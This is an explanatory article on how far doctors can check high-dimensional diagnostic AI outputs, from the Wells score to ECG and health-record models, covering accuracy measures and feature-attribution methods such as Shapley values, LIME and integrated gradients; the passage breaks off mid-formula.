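# Checking AI diagnoses that rest on thousands of data points

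## What goes into an AI diagnosis, and what does the doctor see?

Diagnostic AI systems are computer programs that take in data about a patient and return a judgement about disease, such as a probability, a warning, a marked scan or a paragraph of text. Doctors have used formulas for the same purpose for decades, most of them small enough to work out on paper. The newer systems differ mainly in size. Developers fit them to the records of thousands or millions of past patients, and for each new patient the program combines hundreds to many thousands of input values into one result. This result is called a *high-dimensional prediction* because each input value counts as one dimension. The part of it that the clinician sees is the system's *output*.

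Nobody can redo the AI's calculation by hand, but the doctor still has to decide whether to act on the output, and the patient may want to know what it is based on. How much people can check depends first on what data the system takes in and what it gives back.

### A score that fits on a card

A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the arteries of the lung. The scan normally used to confirm or rule it out, a CT with contrast dye, exposes the patient to radiation, so doctors first estimate how likely a clot is. Many use the Wells score, adding up points for seven yes-or-no questions. *Combining lung ultrasound and Wells score for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* lists the points: 3 for signs of a clot in a deep vein, 3 if embolism is the most likely diagnosis or tied for most likely, 1.5 each for a heart rate above 100, for recent surgery or at least three days of immobility, and for an earlier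 clot, and 1 each for coughing up blood and for cancer. In the largest study the paper cites, 1.3% of patients in the lowest band had an embolism, compared with 16.2% in the middle band and 37.5% of those with more than 6 points.

*Ultrasound Images That Speak*, a case report, gives the sum for a patient who did have an embolism. The only yes was a heart rate above 100, which makes 1.5 points and "low risk". The score was a poor guide here, but anyone can see why: six answers were no, and the blood tests that pointed to a clot and a strained heart are not among the seven questions. Anyone can also see where to disagree. The question about the likeliest diagnosis is a matter of "clinical gestalt", in the words of *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria*, meaning the doctor's own overall impression. A yes there would have brought this patient to 4.5 points and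 into the middle band. (Cut-offs differ a little from source to source, but 4.5 is also in the middle band of *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*, where everything up to 4 counts as low.)

The Wells score is easy to check, though it is neither very accurate nor fully objective. It has only seven inputs, and each is worth a fixed number of points, so a fast pulse adds 1.5 points whatever the other six answers are. High-dimensional systems have many more inputs, and the effect of each one depends on the others.

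### Signals, records and text

Some of these systems take in raw signals and images. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage from twelve angles, called "leads", usually for ten seconds. At 500 samples a second, that makes 10 × 500 × 12 = 60,000 numbers. The model in *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Early Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* estimates whether the heart's main chamber pumps too weakly. It takes in eight of the leads, or 40,000 numbers; the other four can be calculated from leads I and II. A chest X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains a million numbers.

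Each of these numbers means little to a cardiologist on its own. The information is in the patterns they form, and developers rely on training to find which patterns matter. EchoNext, for example, uses an ECG to estimate whether a patient has structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve or a weak heart muscle, which doctors normally diagnose with an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart). *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that EchoNext's developers used more than one million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from over 230,000 patients at eight hospitals, so that the ultrasound supplied the right answer for each ECG. This approach is attractive because conventional reading may miss subtle signals in the ECG, as *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) notes.

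Other systems take in the dated diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory values and nurses' entries in the coded health record. In an early demonstration of the scale this could reach, *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) used the records of 114,003 adults from two American university hospitals, covering 216,221 hospital stays. They divided the records into *tokens*, single data elements such as one drug name at one time or one word of a doctor's note. This produced about 46.9 billion tokens, or roughly 217,000 per stay by the time of discharge. They cite a review in which the median model using electronic records had 27 variables. Although nobody selected the important tokens beforehand, the networks predicted deaths in hospital, readmissions and long stays better than the older scores.

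Later models of medical records use the technology behind chatbots. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) treats a medical history much like a sentence. Its model, Delphi-2M, has a vocabulary of 1,258 "words" (diagnosis codes, death, and a filler for uneventful years), each stamped with an age. It also takes sex, body mass, smoking and drinking as inputs. From the history so far, it computes a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. The model is tiny by current standards, with 2.2 million learned weights. It was trained on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, then tested unchanged on 1.93 million Danes. It did about as well as the usual clinical scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c. When it simulated people's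 futures from the age of 60, it got 17% of the diagnoses right in the first year, compared with 12–13% using age and sex alone.

*SurvivEHR* (Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses British general practice records containing 7.6 billion coded events from 23 million patients. It covers 263 possible next events (74 long-term conditions, 81 classes of drug and 108 kinds of test). The model compresses each patient's history into 384 numbers, from which it computes what is likely to come next, and when. On average, it ranked the actual next event among the top two of the 263 candidates, while ranking events by how common they are would have placed it only in the top 36. But when the model continued from its own predictions, it was no better than the frequency ranking after four steps. For longer forecasts, Gadd and colleagues retrain it on the specific outcome.

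Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic records, probably has the record model closest to use on ordinary wards. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained it on 115 billion events from 118 million patients and describe it, under the name Comet, in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. To estimate the risk of a stroke, for example, the program simulates many continuations of the patient's record, drawing each next event at random according to learned probabilities, and counts how many include a stroke. If 3 of 20 do, the risk is 15%. Epic now calls the model Curiosity, and its *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026) mentions differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms) among the future uses. Twenty healthcare organizations were validating the model in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent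 platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), and Epic plans to release it in March 2027.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, take in text and produce text. A hospital can give an LLM doctors' notes unchanged, and coded entries once a program has replaced each code with a plain-language description. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* used this method to get numbers rather than prose from the LLM, and the resulting predictions were about as good as those of a specialised record model across 15 tasks. *ClinicRealm*, a comparison of LLMs with conventional models, also challenges the older assumption that LLMs are worse at clinical prediction. An LLM can also read the chart and write a diagnosis directly. It produces the diagnosis one word fragment at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on all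 the text so far, and it produces any reasons the same way. Hospitals already use LLMs for the related task of summarizing charts. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic's summaries are in use at more than 300 organizations.

These kinds can overlap. *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Apollo, a model designed to combine the full clinical record, across data types and hospital systems, into one representation of the patient.

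### One patient, from record to alert

Rajkomar and colleagues trace in detail one prediction for a woman with metastatic breast cancer. Her record held 175,639 tokens 24 hours after her admission.

The program first has to turn these into numbers. It rescales the laboratory values, splits the notes into words, puts everything in order of time, and replaces each word or code with a list of numbers that it has learned during training. Then come the weights. In outline, a neural network multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, bends the sums with a simple non-linear function, and hands the results to another layer that does the same again. What remains after the last layer is a single sum, *z*, and a standard final step turns it into a probability:

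$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A *z* of 0 gives 50%. The woman's estimated risk of dying in hospital was 19.9%, which means a *z* of about −1.39. Rajkomar and colleagues combined three different network designs, so their computation was longer. The Wells score is also a weighted sum, but a token in the network doesn't add a fixed amount to the risk. Because of the bending between layers, the amount a fast pulse adds depends on everything else in the record.

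The program sets its own weights during training. It makes a prediction for a past patient whose outcome is on file, and a formula turns the error into a penalty. A common formula, also used by the heart-pumping model above, is cross-entropy. If *p* is the predicted probability of an event, the penalty is −ln *p* if the event happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. A training patient who died after a prediction of 19.9% would add 1.61 to the total penalty, while a prediction of 90% would have added 0.11. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total. It repeats this over the same data many times, and nothing in the procedure ties a particular weight to a medical idea.

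Whether a risk of 19.9% triggers an alert depends on the threshold somebody chooses. This woman's doctors would get a warning if the threshold were 15%, but not if it were 25%. Rajkomar and colleagues compared models at the threshold where each identified 80% of the patients who died. At one of the two hospitals, a team following the new model's alerts would have had to examine 7.4 patients for each one who died, compared with 14.3 for an older score that used 28 variables. The older score had put the woman's risk at 9.3%. She died ten days after admission. No doctor had received either number, because the study used past records.

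On a live ward, the model would also repeat the calculation each time the patient's values were updated, and each update could trigger a true or false alert. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* therefore reports two kinds of test, one with a single prediction point and one that simulates continuous monitoring.

At the end of all this, the clinician sees one or more of the following:

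- a number such as 19.9%, or a band such as "high risk", sometimes with a graph of how the score has moved
- an alert, or no alert (and a silent system looks the same whether the risk was 1% or just under the threshold)
- a scan with a region marked, or a chart with some words highlighted
- a sentence or a paragraph that names a diagnosis

*Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage* sets out an experiment in which clinicians get a score, a graph and a short slide on the theory behind the model. The protocol describes the reasoning behind the scores as "not directly inspectable". For their patient, Rajkomar and colleagues provided more detail in a timeline that highlighted infected fluid around the lungs, antibiotics, a nurse's note of a high risk of pressure ulcers, and the word "pleurx", a brand of chest tube. These highlights look sensible, but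 the researchers made the timeline by training separate networks on each type of data, so no single network processed the whole record to produce them.

### Measures of accuracy

Because a doctor can inspect so little in a single case, the argument for trusting a system rests mostly on how it did over many patients. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, here 0.88. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 0.86. Both values are made up for illustration.

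| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 126 | 214 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 774 | 786 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The doctor who gets an alert needs to know the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Here it is 88 out of 214, or 41%. More than half of the alarms are false, even though the system sorted 862 of the 1,000 patients correctly. Real systems have similar values. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* gives a positive predictive value of 42% at 90% sensitivity for rECHOmmend, another model that predicts structural heart disease from ECGs.

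The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield about 18 true alarms and 137 false ones, so only about one flagged patient in nine would have the disease. A value from a specialist clinic therefore can't be applied directly to a screening programme, where the disease is usually rarer.

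Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, because a lower one catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without the disease, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For predicting deaths in hospital, the model built by Rajkomar and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93 at their two hospitals, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for the older score. Delphi-2M's AUROC averages about 0.76 across diseases and falls to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead.

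A model can have a high AUROC and still give a list of diagnoses with many errors. When Rajkomar and colleagues predicted the full set of discharge diagnoses, they got an AUROC of 0.90 but an F1 score (the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity) of only about 0.40. Nearly all of the 14,025 possible codes were wrong for any given patient, so a model could rank the right codes far above most of the wrong ones and still include many wrong ones.

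The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a system halved accurate risks, its AUROC would stay the same, but patients with a reported risk of 10% would really face 20%. Checking *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would expose this error. Waxler and colleagues checked it by sorting patients by predicted probability into groups of equal size and plotting each group's average prediction against the fraction who went on to have the outcome. With perfect calibration, all points lie on the diagonal. Shmatko and colleagues made a similar comparison in five-year age brackets and found that Delphi-2M's predicted rates closely matched the observed cases.

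All of these measures apply to groups of patients, so the death of the woman with breast cancer does not show that her score of 19.9% was too low. If the score is accurate, about twenty of every hundred patients who receive it will die, and checking this requires counting deaths among many such patients.

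## Why can a doctor not simply recheck the result?

Researchers can count outcomes over hundreds of patients, but a doctor with a single patient would more naturally go through the same data and see whether she reaches the same result. With the Wells score, this takes a minute. With a high-dimensional prediction, she faces five obstacles: there are too many values to read, their effects depend on one another, even specialists cannot see some of the patterns, the right answer may not be known until later, and one doctor sees too few cases to learn from experience how often the system is wrong. A better display or more time would help with only some of these.

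### Too many values to read

Intensive care produces the most data per patient. Manor-Shulman, Beyene and colleagues (2008), in *Quantifying the volume of documented clinical information in critical illness*, counted everything staff documented in a children's intensive care unit from 2000 to 2005. The median was 1,348 items per patient per day, and 2,354 for children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The daily volume grew by 26% over the six years.

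Those figures are old, and other counts vary depending on what they include. Two English hospital trusts recorded an average of 655 items a day for each adult in intensive care, according to *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission*. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (2018), intensive care staff, mostly nurses, entered 633 to 689 values by hand in a twelve-hour shift. Machines add far more data. At the institution described in *Health Care and Precision Medicine Research*, a bedside monitor can send up to 892 channels of data every one to five seconds.

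The notes in a patient's record can also take hours to read. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, a study of 730,968 emergency department visits, the median visit in 2006 had 5 earlier notes on file. By 2022 the medians were 359 notes and 58,662 words, which would take about four hours to read at 240 words a minute. A quarter of that year's visits had more than 162,000 words on file.

If a system uses 5,000 values, a doctor reading one value a second would need 83 minutes to read them all. A patient accumulates that many in less than four days at the pace of the children's unit. Reading the 175,639 tokens in the record of the woman with breast cancer at the same speed would take almost 49 hours.

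Better displays and more time can help a lot with this. A graph turns two hundred potassium values into one line, and two people can share the reading. It is not yet known whether new displays help in practice; *Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* is the protocol of a randomized trial designed to test this. Clinicians also have little spare time. According to the same protocol, they reportedly spend up to half the working day on electronic records, and another hour or two at home. A display also has to leave things out. If it shows 50 of the 5,000 values and the output depended on one of the others, the doctor will miss it.

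### Reading every value does not reproduce the weighing

Suppose the doctor does find the 83 minutes. She then knows every value, but she still doesn't know what they amount to together.

A made-up model with two inputs shows why. Its sum *z* starts at −3, which corresponds to a risk of 4.7%. A fast pulse or a recent operation alone adds 0.5 to *z* and raises the risk to 7.6%. If the model only added these two effects, a patient with both findings would have a *z* of −2 and a risk of 11.9%. But this model adds a further 1.5 when both are present, an effect statisticians call an *interaction*, so the patient's *z* is −0.5 and the risk is 37.8%. A doctor who knew exactly how much each finding adds on its own would still underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

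Two inputs allow one interaction. With 5,000 inputs, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{5000 \times 4999}{2} = 12{,}497{,}500$$

Checking every pair of data points at one pair a second, day and night, would take 145 days. There are also about 20.8 billion groups of three. A neural network doesn't store a list of these combinations, and most of them surely matter very little, but the doctor can't tell which few do matter.

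People also struggle to interpret interactions among only a handful of variables. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked 30 academics and graduate students, all used to this kind of data, to interpret interactions shown in graphs. In the simplest case, described in *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, the difference in height between two bars changes when a second condition changes. Each further variable adds another condition on which the pattern depends. Halford and colleagues chose the task because it is hard to split into smaller ones, so the reader has to consider all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell clearly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell as well, according to the University of Queensland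 (2005), where Halford worked. He called such problems logically possible but "not cognitively manageable".

Doctors plainly use more than four facts about a patient, which they can do by grouping them. *Visual Perception and Pre-Attentive Attributes in Oncological Data Visualisation* puts the capacity of working memory closer to four items than to the traditional seven, especially for people who don't group. An experienced doctor who sees fever, low blood pressure, a fast pulse and a high lactate level can treat all four as one item, "septic shock". Halford's participants had little chance to do this because their data were fictitious, so the experiment probably understates what experts can do in their own field. Still, grouping works only for combinations that the doctor already knows, and training may well give an AI model weights for combinations that nobody has named. *The Flatland Fallacy*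 argues more broadly that people can't reason in more than a few dimensions.

A computer has no such trouble, and anyone who has the program can run it again. Most prediction models will return the same 37.8% for the same data. This rules out a slip in the arithmetic, which was never the main worry. It can't show that the weights make medical sense. (An LLM that draws its words at random may give a different answer the second time, which is at least a warning.)

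A good chart lets a doctor examine a suspicious pair of values, or perhaps three together, but she can't recheck how the AI weighed thousands of them at once, however long she looks.

### Patterns that experts cannot see

Doctors usually check a colleague's diagnosis by looking at the X-ray or ECG themselves and forming their own opinion, rather than by retracing every step of the reasoning. To check a machine's output the same way, they have to be able to see what that output depends on.

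Race on X-rays is the best-known case where they apparently can't. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. On chest X-rays the AUROC lay between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high when the networks met images from hospitals they had not been trained on. The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using:

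- Body mass index on its own gave an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. Age, sex, disease and build together gave at most 0.65.
- Clipping the brightest pixels, which show mostly bone, made almost no difference.
- One ninth of the image was usually about as good as the whole.
- A filter that removed the coarse structure left pictures that the team's radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays. Networks trained on these pictures still did well.

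No region or feature of the images explained how the networks predicted race, but the study has weaknesses. Gichoya and colleagues did not formally test human readers, and relied on the common belief among radiologists that the task is nearly impossible. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, so disease may explain part of the result. The finding also does not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart but race much less well, and that their limited success with race seemed to come from other known differences between the groups.

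A network trained to find disease could also learn to recognise race from the images, and this could affect its output. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which X-ray models wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones, though their own study did not test whether recognising race was the cause. A radiologist might spot that a model had missed a pneumonia, but she could not tell from the image whether race had contributed to the error.

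Invisible patterns can also be useful, and EchoNext, the model that looks for structural heart disease in ECGs, depends on them. Its developers compared it with 13 cardiologists in 3,200 ECG reviews, half of them with the model's help, as NewYork-Presbyterian describes. The model got 77% right, the cardiologists 64% on their own and 69% with its help, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*. (The hospital presents these as shares of the heart disease identified. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, from the partner university's biomedical informatics department, calls the 64% an accuracy, which would also count the patients without disease.)

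If the cardiologists had accepted every output, they would have scored about as well as the model. Their corrections therefore did more harm than good overall, presumably because they couldn't see in the ECG what the model had responded to.

ICNS, a Spanish site that covers new studies, points out that the cardiologists judged the ECGs without a medical history or a physical examination, which put them at a disadvantage in the comparison. The hospital also has a stake in the outcome, because it helped to develop EchoNext and has invested in the company that is building on it.

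A doctor can check the model's result with another test, even when studying the ECG for longer would not help. NewYork-Presbyterian describes a 45-year-old man who came to the emergency department short of breath after breathing wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal, and the staff treated him for asthma and sent him home. The AI model EchoNext had rated his ECG as high risk, so he was called in for an ultrasound, which revealed advanced disease of the heart muscle. He had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis. Because the ultrasound was independent evidence of the disease, nobody had to understand how the model read his ECG.

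### The answer may not exist yet

An ultrasound can show whether a patient has a faulty valve today, but it can't confirm or rule out a forecast. rECHOmmend, for example, forecasts disease a year ahead, according to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*. If a doctor gets an alert, orders an ultrasound the same week and finds a normal heart, the alert may have been false, or the disease may appear in the ninth month. She has to decide what to do before she can find out which.

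More time helps a doctor check the result only if the doctor can wait to see what happens to the patient. With a ten-year forecast from a model such as Delphi-2M, the hospital will probably have replaced the model before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

Even once the outcome is known, treatment makes it hard to tell whether the forecast was right. If a system correctly forecasts a 40% risk of illness without treatment for each of 100 patients, and treatment halves that risk, about 20 will fall ill instead of 40. Anyone who compares the forecasts with the outcomes will think the system overstated the risk twofold. This apparent error grows as doctors respond more effectively to the alerts.

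Some results are never checked with a further test. NewYork-Presbyterian ran EchoNext on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound, and it flagged about 9% of them. Only around half of those flagged then had the ultrasound. Nearly three quarters of the scanned patients had structural heart disease, but the rate may be different among those who weren't scanned, for instance if doctors mostly sent patients who already looked ill. Doctors have even less reason to scan someone the model did not flag, so a missed case may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

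### One doctor sees too few cases

Doctors learn whether to trust a laboratory or a colleague by keeping a rough tally of how often each is right. They could do the same with an alert, but it would take a long time.

Suppose 40% of a system's alerts used to be true, but the share has dropped to 30% because the hospital now treats different patients. Out of 20 alerts, a doctor would expect 8 true ones at the old rate and 6 at the new one. But a system whose rate is still 40% will produce 6 or fewer true alerts out of 20 about a quarter of the time by chance, so a doctor who sees 6 can't tell whether the rate has dropped.

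A standard formula gives the number of alerts she needs. It assumes that she wants no more than a 5% risk of raising a false alarm about the system (a two-sided test, so a rise would count too) and an 80% chance of noticing the drop if it is real:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} + 0.84\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}}{0.4 - 0.3}\right)^2 \approx 181$$

The 1.96 belongs to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. The square roots measure how much single yes-or-no results scatter at each rate. Out of 181 alerts, about 72 would be true at the old rate and 54 at the new one, and she should become suspicious at 59 or fewer. Larger drops show up much sooner:

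| Share of true alerts falls from 40% to | Alerts needed | Weeks, at two alerts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 181 | 91 |
| 20% | 42 | 21 |
| 10% | 16 | 8 |

So at two alerts a week, a doctor needs about a year and nine months to notice a drop of ten percentage points, and during that time a larger share of the flagged patients go through needless tests. That assumes every alert gets a definite answer and the doctor already knows the old rate was 40%. If only half the patients get the confirming test, as with EchoNext, the wait doubles. If she must estimate the old rate from her own patients, she needs about 356 alerts before the change and another 356 after it. And if the drop affects only one group of patients, who account for a tenth of her alerts, she needs about 17 years to collect 181 alerts from that group.

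A doctor can catch a gross error by checking a few patients. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released relative of EchoNext, on 45,878 patients at a different hospital. The model's average predicted probability of a build-up of fluid around the heart was 39%, but only 0.6% of the patients had one. If the 39% were right, the probability of ten ultrasounds in a row showing no such fluid would be below 1%. But the model's AUROC for structural heart disease as a whole was 0.79 in this study, compared with 0.82 on the developers' own test data, and no doctor could notice a difference that small at the bedside.

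In principle, a doctor can overcome this obstacle with longer experience. Pooling alerts is quicker, since twenty such doctors would together reach 181 in less than five weeks.

### From fully to barely checkable

Doctors can still check some outputs of large models. A program that marks a clot on a CT scan may process millions of pixel values in a way that no radiologist can follow, but a radiologist can check the marked spot for a dark gap in the bright dye. If the program marks nothing, checking takes more work, because she has to read the whole scan to confirm that there is no clot. How far a doctor can check an output depends much more on whether it leads her to something she can examine herself than on the number of inputs.

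Doctors follow up an ECG alert with another test rather than by checking a visible spot. Hospitals can use alerts for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle in routine care, and one such model had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. Shaulian and colleagues note that a positive result still needs confirmation by imaging.

Written answers are harder to classify because one paragraph can contain very different kinds of claims. Ashoo (2026) separates three checks in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter. The first, which is quick, is whether the cited sources exist and contain the claims attributed to them. The second, which is slow, is whether the model interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and the patients they excluded. The third is whether the conclusion follows from all the sources together and suits this patient. For this last check,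 the doctor may have to rebuild the whole argument, in which case the system has saved her little work.

The table runs from outputs that a doctor can check completely to those she can barely check at all.

| Output | What the doctor can do | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Wells score | Redo the sum | Nothing in the calculation |
| Clot marked on a CT scan | Look at the marked spot | Clots elsewhere, unless she reads the whole scan |
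| Statement with a source in the chart or a study | Open the source and read the passage | Relevant facts that the answer omits |
| ECG alert for present heart disease | Order an ultrasound | Disease in patients without an alert |
| Written conclusion drawn from many findings | Weigh the findings again, as far as time allows | Interactions among more than a few of them |
| Risk of dying during this hospital stay | Wait, then compare scores and outcomes over many patients | Whether this patient's score was right |
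| Risk of a disease within ten years | Look for obvious errors in the input data | Nearly everything else, until long after the decision |

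## How do feature scores and heat maps explain a result, and where do they mislead?

A risk of 60% gives a doctor little to examine, so many systems add an explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the model has run. The usual kind is *feature attribution*, which gives each input, or "feature", a share of the credit for the output. The doctor sees the largest shares as a list or a bar chart. On an image, the shares appear as colours in a *heat map*, or saliency map. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies in which people, typically fewer than 25 clinicians, tried out medical decision aids with explanations. Over 80% of the studies used methods such as SHAP, which produces lists, and Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps.

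An attribution is *faithful* if it matches what the model actually computed, even if it looks absurd to a doctor. If a model detects pneumonia from a marker in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful heat map highlights that corner. A map that highlighted the lung would look much more plausible but would misrepresent how the model reached its result.

### Dividing fifty points between two findings

Suppose a model estimates the risk of dying in hospital from two findings, low blood pressure and high lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. With neither finding, the risk is 10%. Either one alone raises it to 20%, and both together raise it to 60%. If a patient has both, how many of the extra 50 percentage points come from the lactate?

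Adding high lactate to a patient with neither finding raises the risk by 10 points, while removing it from a patient with both lowers the risk by 40. Both numbers are correct, but a bar chart can show only one of them.

The *Shapley value* is a compromise between them. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among players whose usefulness depends on who else is playing. The procedure brings in the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the result on arrival, and averages over every possible order. If *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the model's result when it knows only the inputs in the group *S*, the credit for input *i* is

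$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square brackets hold what *i* adds to a group that does not yet include it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. Two inputs have two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

$$\phi_{\text{lactate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60-20) = 25$$

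Low blood pressure also gets 25 points, and the parts add up to the whole: 10 + 25 + 25 = 60. This is weak evidence that the scores are faithful to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method designed to make the parts add up will pass that test automatically.

The doctor sees two bars of +25. Suppose a nurse discovers that the cuff was faulty and the blood pressure is normal. Subtracting the blood pressure bar gives 35%, but the model's new result would be 20%. Subtraction would work for a different model, in which the two findings don't interact and either alone gives 35%, yet both models have the same bar chart for this patient. Software can calculate extra scores for pairs of inputs, but a list with one line per input can't show them.

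LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the credit in another way. It relies on the idea that even a complicated model behaves almost like a simple sum for patients who are very similar to one another. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The program makes many copies of the patient's data with some of the values altered.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
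3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the real patient.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and the weights in this sum become the explanation.

The lactate example has only four possible copies, counting the unaltered one. If a copy's weight halves with each altered finding, the best-fitting sum gives each finding 30 points. If all copies count equally, each finding gets 25. The faster the weight falls with each alteration, the closer each score comes to 40. No medical fact determines how fast the weight should fall.

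| Procedure | Points for each finding | Sum (the real rise is 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the finding to a patient with neither | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 50 |
| LIME, weight halved per altered finding | 30 | 60 |
| Remove the finding from a patient with both | 40 | 80 |

Each row is a correct calculation for the same patient and model, but the rows answer different questions. A doctor who sees only the bars usually can't tell which question they answer.

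### What gets harder with thousands of inputs

The exact Shapley formula needs the model's result for every possible subset of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets, twenty have 1,048,576, and for 5,000 the number of subsets has 1,506 digits. In practice, programs therefore estimate the values, usually with one of a group of methods called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). The most general, KernelSHAP, tries a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does but with weights chosen to approximate Shapley values. A much faster version exists for models made of decision trees.

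LIME's simple sums also work poorly with many dimensions, and the user has to set how many inputs they include, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* adds that the selected inputs may leave out clinically relevant factors, and that a different random sample can produce a different explanation for the same patient.

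SHAP scores also depend on the patients used for comparison. Most models need a number for every input, so SHAP replaces a missing input with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. The baseline of 10% is the average prediction for this comparison group. A high lactate that adds many points when the comparison group is healthy outpatients would add fewer if the group were intensive care patients, many of whom also have high lactate.

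How the program fills gaps matters most when inputs are correlated, as most medical measurements are. Haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen) and haematocrit (the share of the blood that consists of red cells) nearly always fall together. Suppose a model raises the risk from 10% to 30% when haemoglobin is low and ignores haematocrit. If the program fills gaps with values from random patients, haemoglobin gets all 20 percentage points. If it uses values from patients who match on the known values, a low haematocrit implies a low haemoglobin, so each gets 10. The second method therefore credits haematocrit, which the model never used. The first method avoids this error but runs the model on patients with a low haemoglobin and a normal haematocrit, who hardly exist. A neural network's results for such patients may be meaningless.

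Changing the format of an input can change its score even when the prediction stays the same. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept the classifier fixed and converted one input, age, from a continuous number into bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45–94% of cases, depending on the setting, age's SHAP score changed a lot while the class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same, so the ranking seems more dependable here than the scores. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the same calculation.

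A short list of top inputs can leave out most of what raised a patient's score. Suppose a model with 5,000 inputs raises a patient's risk by 40 points above the baseline, and the top ten inputs contribute 1.5 points each. The list then accounts for 15 of the 40 points. The other 25 come from 4,990 inputs that contribute 0.005 points on average, and no doctor would read a list that long. The omitted inputs can also include large opposing effects that nearly cancel out. A display could at least print "these ten inputs account for 15 of 40 points" under the chart.

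### How a program colours an image

A million pixels have too many subsets to test. One solution is to treat each patch of the image as a single input and apply LIME or SHAP to the patches. Another is to use *gradients*. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. A program can compute the gradients for all the pixels at once, using the same technique that it uses to adjust weights in training.

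A gradient describes only small changes. If a network is already certain that it has found a fracture, making one pixel a little brighter changes almost nothing, so even decisive pixels can have gradients near zero. *Integrated gradients* addresses this problem by starting from a baseline image, often a black one, and fading in the real image step by step. The credit for pixel *i* is

$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

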